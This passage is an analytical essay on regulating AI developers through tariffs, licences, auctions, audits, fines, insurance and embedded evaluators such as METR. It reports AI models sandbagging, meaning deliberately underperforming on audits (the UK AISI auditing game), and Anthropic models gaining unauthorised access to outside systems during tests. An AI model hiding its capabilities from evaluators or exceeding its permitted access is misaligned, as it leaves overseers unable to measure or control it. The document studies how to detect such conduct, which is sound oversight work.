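AEP Ohio gave the companies in its queue 45 days to request and pay for an engineering study, and they did so for 13,023 megawatts at 36 sites. After seeing the plans and the contracts, they signed for 5,642 megawatts. Each step cut the queue by about 57%. The utility had signed contracts for another 12,219 megawatts before the tariff, which brought the total to nearly 18,000. By comparison, its customers' peak demand in recent years was between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts, according to Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*.

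AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, which one of its directors called "tire kickers". The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which opposes the tariff, argues that the 30,000 megawatts were never real. It accuses the utility of counting speculative demand twice (Evans, 2025, *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility’s data center billing plan*). Its president also says the utility never used that figure as a planning forecast. If so, the tariff removed many false requests but improved the official forecast by much less than the fall in the queue suggests.

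The first drop probably consisted mostly of speculative or duplicate requests. A study fee is small compared with the cost of a large data centre, so it would hardly have put off a serious developer, although some real projects may already have gone elsewhere while the utility wasn't making new connections. The second drop is harder to interpret, because a developer may have wanted to build but been unable to provide the collateral or commit to 12 years. The tariff therefore selects partly for financial strength as well as honest intentions. OMA's *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025) warned that the tariff would discourage investment. Nobody seems to have published an account of what happened to the projects that left.

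Some very large projects have still gone ahead. Contracted large loads at AEP, the utility's parent company, rose by 22% to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of a 10.4-gigawatt data centre in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). The data centre appears to be SoftBank's project, which comes with about 10.2 gigawatts of its own gas-fired generation (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). A project of that size provides little evidence about whether the tariff drove away smaller developers.

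Regulators in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have approved similar tariffs for AEP's utilities, according to Utility Dive. The manufacturers have challenged Ohio's tariff in the state's Supreme Court. In August 2026, Ohio's regulators ordered AEP Ohio to add further protections for other customers (Ford, 2026, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*).

### Fryer's choice between transparency and liability

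The economist Roland Fryer proposed a menu for AI companies in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026. He argued that giving every company the same rules produces paperwork without showing which companies are risky. Under his proposal, a company could either choose light rules and open itself fully to a certified auditor, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm it causes, even if it wasn't careless. The prospect of an audit should lead risky companies to choose liability.

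An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion of harm. A safer developer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing one, so its expected liability is $20 million. A riskier developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so its expected liability is $100 million. The transparent option costs $10 million, plus a $300 million penalty if the auditor finds the developer is risky. The table gives each developer's expected cost.

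| Developer | Transparency | Secrecy, if it can pay for all the harm | Secrecy, if it can pay only $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | $10 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| Riskier, with a 50% chance of detection | $160 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Riskier, with a 10% chance of detection | $40 million | $100 million | $20 million |

The menu separates the developers as intended if they can pay for all the harm and the auditor detects half of the risky ones. The riskier developer chooses liability whenever the chance of detection is above 30%.

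A developer's choice from the menu reveals its level of risk, provided that an auditor can recognise a risky developer and a court can measure the harm and trace it to the right model. A developer that could make its model underperform during the audit, known as sandbagging, would lower the chance of detection. If that chance is 10%, the riskier developer prefers transparency and gets the light rules meant for safe companies. Full access should make sandbagging harder to hide than in an ordinary test, because the auditor can also look for signs of it in the training records and staff messages.

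The last column shows another way the menu can fail. A company can't pay more than it has, so its expected liability may be far below the expected harm. Both developers then choose secrecy, and the regulator learns nothing from their choices. Compulsory insurance could help if any insurer would cover losses that large.

Even when the menu works, it reveals less than a regulator might want. A grid operator only needs to know whom to cut off first. But when a developer chooses liability, the regulator still doesn't know whether the developer's model is good at hacking or at helping people make weapons, and has given up the right to look. The menu also depends on developers knowing how risky their own models are.

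### Licences that pay according to test results

The first section mentioned the licences of Singh and colleagues, which cap a provider's price according to its test results. Write *C* for the entry fee, and π(*z*) for the most that a provider with licence π can charge after test result *z*. No licence can be worth more than a market cap *R*. The regulator designs the licences so that, on average,

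E[π(*z*)] ≤ *C* for every licence, if the provider doesn't meet the standard, and

E[π(*z*)] > *C* for at least one licence, if it does.

A provider that fails the standard therefore can't expect to recover its fee and has no reason to enter, while one that meets it can expect a profit. In one of their experiments the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. Suppose a licence is worth 250 if the provider passes a test and nothing if it fails. For the fee to deter providers below the standard, they must have at most a 6% chance of passing, because 6% of 250 is 15. A good provider with a 50% chance of passing expects 125, or 110 after the fee.

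The regulator can also let the value build up as test results come in. In one version, the licence starts at the value of the fee, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(*h* − τ),

where *h* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ is the required accuracy and λ is a stake that the provider chooses. With τ at 0.6 and λ at 1, a correct answer multiplies the value by 1.4 and a wrong one by 0.4. A provider with exactly 60% accuracy breaks even on average. After ten questions, a licence that began at 15 is worth about 124 if nine answers were correct, but less than 1 if only five were.

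Singh and colleagues tested a related licence on image classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could do well by using the background. The licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the cap of 250, while a model trained in the ordinary way never recovered its fee of 15.

#### Why the non-compliant set must be convex

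Their main theorem gives the condition under which such licences can exist. The set of test-result distributions that fail the standard must be closed and convex. Convex means that any random mixture of two failing distributions also fails. To see why this is necessary, suppose that neither P nor Q can recover the fee with any licence. A provider that produces P with probability λ (now a mixing probability) and Q otherwise expects

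λE_P[π] + (1 − λ)E_Q[π] ≤ λ*C* + (1 − λ)*C* = *C*.

So the mixture can't recover the fee either. If the mixture complies with the standard, the licences wrongly exclude it. Any licence the regulator adds to let the mixture in would also be profitable for at least one of P and Q.

A closed set includes its boundary. If no provider with accuracy below 60% can recover the fee, then a provider with exactly 60% can't either, because expected revenue changes smoothly with accuracy. The regulator therefore has to require accuracy above 60%, not 60% or more. When both conditions hold, then for any compliant provider, the regulator can find a licence that is profitable for that provider but not for any provider that fails the standard.

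Checklists usually break the convexity condition. Suppose a service must score above 0.6 on two tests. One model scores 0.9 and 0.5, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9, so each fails one test. But a provider that sends each request to one of them at random averages 0.7 on each test and passes, without improving either model.

Whether this matters depends on what the tests measure. If they measure accuracy, customers might be content with 0.7 on both. If they measure how often safeguards stop an attack, an attacker can repeat a request until it reaches the model with the weaker safeguard.

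The regulator can respond by also banning every mixture of failing models, but this excludes some good models. If the tests use separate questions and any pair of scores is possible, a provider could mix a model that scores 1.0 and 0.6 with one that scores 0.6 and 1.0 to score 0.8 on both tests. To ban every such mixture, the regulator would have to reject any service whose two scores average 0.8 or less, including an honest model that scores 0.75 on both. Singh and colleagues also suggest a threshold for a weighted average of the scores. That satisfies the theorem, but a threshold of 0.6 for the plain average would let in both of the original failing models.

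A provider can sometimes obtain a licence by mixing banned models. In one example, three banned models each produced the same three possible results, two with a probability of 35% and one with a probability of 30%, and the 30% result was different for each model. A provider that used all three models equally produced each result a third of the time. It received a valuable licence from a regulator that compared it with each banned model separately, but not from one that also banned mixtures.

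#### What a developer could do by underperforming

The licences elicit compliance because a provider enters only if it expects to meet the standard. The regulator must be able to test the same service that customers use and enforce the limit on what the provider charges. The provider must also care about the fee. A company that wanted publicity, for example, might enter at a loss.

Underperforming on a test only makes the licence less valuable if the standard requires a desirable property, such as accuracy or strong safeguards. But if the standard requires a model to lack a dangerous capability, a strong model that fails on purpose gets the same results as a weak one, so no licence can be profitable for the provider of one and not the other. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate failure, because it treats the distribution of results as the provider's fixed type.

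### An auction for safer models

Fryer's menu and the licences let each developer decide without considering its competitors. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) instead propose an auction in which developers compete. The 2026 conference version is titled *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence*.

Developers spend money to make their models comply with a standard, then submit them to the regulator. The regulator rejects any model below a threshold and approves the rest for release. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer of the more compliant model in each pair. Economists call this an all-pay auction because developers that lose have also spent their money.

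With a threshold alone, every participating developer would spend just enough to reach it. Let *p* be the cost of reaching the threshold, *v* the premium's value to a developer, and F(*z*) the share of developers that value it at *z* or less. In the auction's equilibrium, a developer spends

*b* = *p* + *v*F(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ F(*z*) d*z*.

This is more than *p* for any developer that has some chance of winning. Suppose reaching the threshold costs $50 million and developers' values for the premium are spread evenly between zero and $40 million. The formula becomes *b* = 50 + *v*²/80, in millions of dollars. A developer that values the premium at $20 million spends $55 million and wins half the time, so it gains $10 million on average for an extra $5 million. It would never win if it spent only $50 million, and although $70 million would guarantee a win, the extra $20 million would use up the whole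 value of the premium.

Bornstein and colleagues calculate that the auction raises participation by up to 15% and spending on compliance by up to 20%, compared with a threshold alone. These figures come from assumed distributions of developers' values rather than data from real companies. The threshold-only scheme pays no premium, so some of the increase in participation presumably comes from offering developers more money. A fairer comparison would give both schemes the same budget.

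Random pairing can be unfair because the two most compliant models might face each other. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the pairing many times, or setting each developer's share of the premium by rank so that the median developer gets half of it.

The auction gets developers to comply, and their spending shows how much they value the premium. The regulator has to score every model on one scale, using test data similar to the developers' own. A single scale can hide a serious weakness if strong results elsewhere offset it.

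The equilibrium also depends on better compliance costing more. To support this assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on datasets with different shares of minority faces. As the share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4. That is reasonable evidence for fairness, where improvement requires collecting more data. But if part of the score depends on lacking a dangerous capability, a developer can improve that part cheaply by making its model fail the test. In the example above, a developer that could fake the required score for $1 million would have little reason to spend $55 million on real improvements. The premium would then go to the developer best at hiding what its model could do.

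### A menu that doesn't need a capability test

The AI proposals all rely to some extent on an audit or a test, which a developer may be able to manipulate. Priority service doesn't rely on either, because a customer that claims not to need reliable power loses it. A regulator could try something similar with developers, though this is an inference and not a published proposal.

Suppose a developer can either accept full duties that cost $30 million or promise not to sell its model for any cybersecurity work. A developer whose model is very good at hacking would lose $80 million in sales under the ban, so it accepts the duties. A developer whose model is poor at hacking would lose only $2 million, so it accepts the ban. Neither would gain anything by deliberately failing a test, because the choice doesn't depend on test results. The regulator would have to monitor how customers use the model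 to enforce the ban. It would also have to prevent the developer from using a hidden capability internally.

This could work only for capabilities that are worth a lot of money. There is a large legal market for finding flaws in software, but hardly any for helping people make biological weapons. A developer whose model could do that would lose almost nothing by promising not to sell the service, so it would accept the ban and avoid the duties, just as a developer with a harmless model would.

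## How often to audit, how much to fine, and what audits detect

A menu can't separate developers by dangerous capabilities that have no market value, so a regulator concerned about them has to check reports and punish false ones. In the earlier example of a $30 million gap, the fine had to be at least the gain from lying divided by the chance of getting caught. That calculation left out the possibility that an audit wrongly accuses an honest developer.

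### The deterrence condition

Let G be what a developer gains from a false report and F the fine. The regulator catches and fines a liar with probability *p*, and wrongly fines an honest developer with probability *q*. A liar can expect G − *p*F and an honest developer −*q*F, so honesty is at least as profitable if

(*p* − *q*)F ≥ G.

Suppose an honest report would keep a product off the market for four weeks, and the product earns $5 billion a year. Four weeks of sales are about $385 million. Using that figure for G probably overstates the gain, because customers would make some of the purchases later. If the regulator catches 40% of liars and never accuses an honest developer, the fine must be at least $0.96 billion. If it also fines one honest developer in ten, the minimum rises to $1.28 billion, and each honest developer loses $128 million on average. If *q* is as high as *p*, no fine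 deters lying, because honest developers expect to pay as much as liars do.

A law can lower *q* by excusing mistakes made in good faith, as California's does. But a liar can also claim good faith, which lowers *p*.

The statutory fines are small by this measure. California's maximum of $1 million is less than two hours' sales of the product, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation is about five hours' sales. For a large company, the EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or about 11 days' turnover. If the company sells only this product, the fine can't deter a lie that avoids a delay of more than 11 days, even if the regulator catches every liar and never makes a mistake. If the regulator catches only 40% of liars, that limit falls to about four days.

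A company with other products risks a larger fine for the same lie, because the EU's maximum fine rises with turnover. The maximum is $0.96 billion at a turnover of $32 billion and $1.28 billion at about $43 billion.

Suspending the product might work better than a fine, because the developer loses more from a suspension when the product earns more. If an audit had a 40% chance of catching a liar and never accused an honest developer, a ten-week suspension would cancel the expected gain from avoiding a four-week delay, whatever the product earned. But a suspension would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. The figures are invented, and no published work seems to apply the condition to AI developers in this way.

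### How many reports to audit

Both probabilities depend on how often the regulator audits. Suppose it audits a share *a* of reports, and an audit finds a liar guilty with probability *d* and an honest developer guilty with probability *e*. Then *p* = *ad* and *q* = *ae*, and the condition becomes

*a*(*d* − *e*)F ≥ G.

With a fine of $2 billion, *d* at 80% and *e* at 10%, the regulator must audit about 28% of reports to remove the gain of $385 million. Doubling the fine halves the number of audits needed. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that heavy fines and rare checks are a cheap way to deter offences, because fines, unlike checks, don't cost money.

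The regulator can also choose which reports to audit. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend studied contracts in which one side knows its own income and the other has to pay to check it. Suppose a shopkeeper owes a lender $110. If the lender accepted less whenever the shopkeeper reported poor takings, the shopkeeper would always report poor takings. In the best contract without random checks, the shopkeeper either pays the fixed $110 without an inspection or reports being unable to pay, in which case the lender inspects the books and takes whatever money there is.

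We can infer from Townsend's result that a regulator should audit the AI developers that report weak models and so qualify for lighter duties. A developer that reports a strong model and accepts the strict duties has no reason to lie. However, these audits can produce many false accusations. In the earlier example, nine developers in ten had weak models. If all ten report a weak model and the regulator audits them all, it can expect to accuse 0.8 liars and 0.9 honest developers, so more than half of its accusations would be wrong.

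Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* that auditing suspicious reports at random is generally better than auditing all of them. If the penalty is heavy enough, auditing every suspicious report deters lying more than necessary, so the regulator can save money by auditing fewer. In the example, with a perfect audit and a fine of $2 billion, auditing one "weak" report in five would be enough to deter lying. Mookherjee and Png also found that the regulator should reward those it audits and finds honest.

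The reward can make up for a fine that a company is unable to pay. Suppose a developer with the same $385 million at stake can pay at most $500 million. With *d* at 80% and *e* at 10%, the expected difference between lying and honesty is only 0.7 × $500 million = $350 million, so even auditing every report won't deter it. If the regulator pays R to each developer that passes an audit, the condition becomes

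*a*(*d* − *e*)(F + R) ≥ G.

A reward of $100 million makes honesty worthwhile if the regulator audits at least 92% of reports. The reward works because liars pass audits less often than honest developers do. If both passed equally often, neither a larger reward nor a larger fine would help.

Audits also look wasteful when they succeed in deterring false reports. If every developer is honest, the auditors find nothing, and a government may be tempted to cut their budget. Developers that expect such cuts have less reason to be honest.

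### The sandbagging game

The best experimental evidence on *d* and *e* for hidden capabilities comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities by underperforming on some tests (sandbagging). The other three were honest, but the team had chosen or altered them to be confusing. To win, the other team, made up of three or four auditors, had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each honest one, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

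In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and measured activity inside the models, but could not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They judged each of the three honest models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. They were confident that only one of the five should be deployed, and that model was one of the two sandbaggers.

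The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. This time they got two models right. They identified the sandbagger they had missed, and their suspicion of one honest model fell from 91% to 49%. But they were still wrong about the other two honest models, and their suspicion of the sandbagger they had caught earlier fell from 93% to 49%.

| Model | Truth | Suspicion after phase one | Suspicion after phase two |
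|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The most useful technique was training a model on a single correct demonstration of a task from the test. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, whereas training on different tests didn't. The auditors ran out of time before trying this technique on the test where Oak was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew. But the training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score isn't proof of sandbagging.

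If real audits performed as these did, fines would make matters worse. In the first phase, the auditors accused one of the two sandbaggers and all three honest models, which would make *d* − *e* negative. But Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a trial game, are too small a sample to estimate detection rates. Even if the true rate of false accusations were 37%, auditors would accuse all three honest models about one time in twenty. The honest models were also harder cases than an auditor would normally see.

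The experiment has other limits. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. The first team trained its models directly to underperform, which fairly imitates a dishonest developer. A model that underperforms without having been trained to do so might be harder to restore with one demonstration.

The result is more encouraging for a regulator that wants to know what a model can do and doesn't need to prove that anyone lied. The regulator could train every model on a few demonstrations before testing it, and base the developer's duties on the score after training. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. If the training works, underperforming gains the developer nothing, and the deterrence condition holds without a fine. But an auditor would need permission to train the model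 and correct answers to train it on.

No later game seems to have been large enough to provide detection rates. A more basic problem for evaluations in 2026 is that tests may be too easy for the strongest models. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the tests alone.

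For Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. That may have been the best use of ten working days, but such an audit can't do much to catch a developer that lies.

### Secret schedules, sample sizes and suspicion

Developers have to report repeatedly. California's quarterly risk summaries, for example, add up to 12 reports in three years. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated 12 rounds of reporting to see which kinds of cheating different audit policies would catch.

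In each round, the simulated firm reports a figure between 0 and 1, which could be the share of cases its system handles correctly. It also says how many cases the figure is based on. If the auditor checks that round, it learns the true figure *m* and flags the report *r* when

|*r* − *m*| > 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of cases. The right-hand side allows for chance. For a report of 0.5, it is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 10 points with 100.

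The table shows how many rounds pass, on average, before the auditor flags a firm that exaggerates by 5 points. Under the first policy, the auditor announces that it will check every third round. The second adds a rule that flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the third, the auditor plans only two checks but checks every later round once it sees a gap of more than 4 points.

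| Firm's behaviour | Every third round | Every third round, with a sample floor | More audits after suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exaggerates | 2 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
| Exaggerates only when no audit is due | Never | Never | Never |
| Exaggerates and cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 | Never | 2 rounds | Never |

Publishing the audit schedule lets a firm exaggerate whenever it won't be audited. In another version, the auditor chose four of the 12 rounds at random to audit. When the firm knew which four, the auditor never caught it. When the rounds were secret, Burnat and Davidson tested one firm that always exaggerated and another that guessed the schedule and was honest in the rounds it expected to be audited. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first firm and 2.1 for the second.

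A minimum sample size stops a firm from using weak evidence to avoid detection, but it also flags an honest firm that has only a few cases to report. If a firm always exaggerates, suspicion-triggered audits reduce the number of unaudited false reports from eight under the three-round schedule to four. But a firm that knows when the two planned checks are due can exaggerate in the other ten rounds without arousing suspicion.

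More audits also mean more false accusations. The formula flags an honest report about 5% of the time, so over four audits an honest firm has roughly a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Burnat and Davidson's stricter version keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 6.5% or less, but needs 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a firm that reports the most flattering of five possible estimates.

The benchmark includes no gains or fines, so it doesn't establish which strategy a firm would choose. Suppose each false report brings in *g*, and an auditor who never makes mistakes secretly picks four of 12 rounds to check. A firm that lies once has a one-in-three chance of getting caught, so a fine of 3*g* deters it. But if the regulator charges only one fine however many lies the audit finds, a firm that lies in all 12 rounds gains 12*g*, and the fine has to be 12*g* to deter it. Fining each false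 report found keeps the necessary fine at 3*g* per report. California's penalty rightly applies to each violation.

In the simulation, every audit reveals the truth. Audits of compute records may be nearly that reliable, but the sandbagging game suggests that audits of capabilities often won't be.

### When the company chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors must also be willing to report the lies they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions for the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. The rest had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of their measurements,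 and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed.

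Several American proposals for AI resemble the old system in Gujarat. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, governments would license private verification organisations, and developers would typically choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to use such organisations. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five of these organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have shielded certified developers from liability.

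Bova and colleagues (2024) warn in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors for each violation they find can backfire. In their model, developers see how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to work, and proper auditing costs an auditor one unit more than superficial auditing. If developers behave well whenever they face a good auditor, that auditor finds no violations and earns no reward, so auditors have no reason to pay for good methods. A flat subsidy doesn't help, because superficial auditors receive it too.

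Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors every time, except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. In a simplified version of their model, let the payment be *s* and the chance that the government discovers a miss be *m*. A good auditor earns *s* − 1 and a superficial one, whose clients are all unsafe, earns (1 − *m*)*s*. Good auditing pays if

*ms* ≥ 1.

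If the government discovers a quarter of the misses, the payment has to be at least four times the extra cost of proper auditing, and if it discovers none, no payment is large enough. The government therefore still has to watch the market itself, even with private auditors.

### Insurers

AI Frontiers proposes replacing hired verifiers with compulsory liability insurance, which would put an insurer's own money behind its assessment of a developer. LawAI explains that insurers might act as regulators because reducing risks lets them offer lower premiums and win customers, and because every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money. Car insurers, for example, provide safety training and install devices that monitor driving.

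CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is less optimistic, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed a way to verify customers' security. An insurer that asks a developer how dangerous its model is faces the same problem as a regulator, because the developer may not answer truthfully.

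Insurers also care only about the losses they cover. Suppose a developer's policy pays at most $5 billion, and the developer reports a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster in a given year when the real chance is 1 in 500. The lie adds $9 million a year to the insurer's expected claims, so the insurer won't spend more than that to uncover it. The hidden risk to the public amounts to $180 million a year. The insurer's expected loss will be smaller than the public's whenever the policy covers only part of the harm.

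Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that would cover developers' disaster losses and charge each developer according to its risk. The government would then set the incentives directly, but it would have to measure the risk. Trout also notes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, in which investors' money sits in a separate fund from the start, so payment doesn't depend on the developer's remaining assets. But the bonds pay out only after a defined catastrophe, and a developer could hide a capability for years without triggering a payout.

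### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions, but it can't veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

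OpenAI followed in November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work within an agreed scope. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In October, METR had described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned AI agents. The two found several new vulnerabilities.

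Preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal problems before the auditors start looking. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found another set of transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, which revealed a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The July disclosure was therefore incomplete, apparently by mistake. A regulator that fined every inaccurate report would have fined Anthropic for it, and would have given the company a reason to stop searching.

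#### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

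The conclusion therefore depends heavily on knowing what the models can do. A main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that claim were wrong, METR's main reason for agreeing would no longer hold.

The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they began work before the new access arrangements. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. To its credit, it did neither, and METR's conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks. But readers can't learn much about a veto's effects from published reviews, because they never see the vetoed ones, so removing the veto in October was an improvement.

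With greater access, METR found a less obvious problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed on November 5 that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had also found, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the previous version of this section did not adequately support its conclusion.

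Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the wording of Anthropic's public and private reports. The public report described the acceleration of research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may well have been true, and an audit that looks only for false statements would have passed it, even though it hid how close the company was to a factor of 2.

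However, the public can't check METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it described what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which makes METR's incentives important.

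#### How independent are the evaluators?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

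The criticism of METR's ties is fair, but its recent reviews don't look like the work of a captured auditor. METR wasn't paid for its September evaluation, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary. In August, METR reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it probably doesn't depend on any one developer's fees. The criticism that it lacks authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but a developer that disliked METR's findings could end the arrangement or choose a friendlier evaluator next time.

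Some of the reforms from Gujarat would help with this. A central fund could pay evaluators, and a regulator could assign them at random, though this would make little difference while so few organisations can do the work. Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions again, but a model that fools one evaluator may fool the next in the same way.

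A regulator could instead test the evaluators by sending them a mix of honest models and models it knows are hiding abilities, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its game. It could base their pay on how many they classified correctly, and with enough of these tests it could estimate *d* and *e*. No published work seems to propose paying AI auditors this way. The difficulty is that the regulator would have to make the planted models as hard to expose as a deceptive developer's, and it can't know how hard those are to expose.

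## Why a developer would take part

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators in voluntarily, and either company could end the arrangement. Fines and audits don't deter a developer that never joined the scheme, so a regulator that relies on volunteers has to make joining worthwhile. This is the participation constraint from the first section, which electricity programmes also have to meet whenever they recruit a customer.

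### How an electricity programme keeps its customers

A household that declines a demand-response programme keeps buying power at its ordinary tariff. Joining has to leave it at least as well off, after counting the discomfort of cutting back and the risk of penalties. Muthirayan and colleagues note that inaccurate baselines can hurt recruitment because some customers receive less than they have earned.

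Their own mechanism penalises households that don't get a call but use less than they reported. The penalty must be at least the price of power (15 cents in their example), and they recommend setting it no higher to avoid discouraging people from joining. A higher penalty wouldn't make reports more honest, since households can use extra power to avoid it. In their model it wouldn't hurt honest households either, because those households always use exactly what they reported, but real households sometimes use less.

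Household A in the earlier example reports a baseline of 5 kilowatt-hours and is called 18.75% of the time. When called, it receives 65 cents for each kilowatt-hour it gives up, although it would accept 25. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the family has to leave unexpectedly and uses none of this power. With a penalty of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, joining still earns the household about 36 cents per event on average. With a penalty of $10 per kilowatt-hour, it loses about $1.64 on average, because if the family is away and isn't called, nobody is home to switch on the oven and it owes $50.

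### What a developer can do instead

A developer's alternative to joining depends on the law around the scheme. The numbers in the rest of this section are invented, and applying the participation constraint to developers in this way is mostly inference.

Under a legal duty such as the EU AI Act, a developer that won't report must leave the market or withhold its model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If European sales earn a developer $1 billion in profit and the duties cost it $100 million, it will stay even without a reward, but a developer that sells little in Europe might leave.

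A developer that stays out of a voluntary scheme can carry on as before, so the scheme has to offer benefits that outweigh the burdens of joining. But staying out may be risky. After the export controls of June 2026, an American developer could reasonably fear that refusing to give the government early access would lead to something worse. Such a threat gives developers a reason to join, but no reason to reveal more than they have to.

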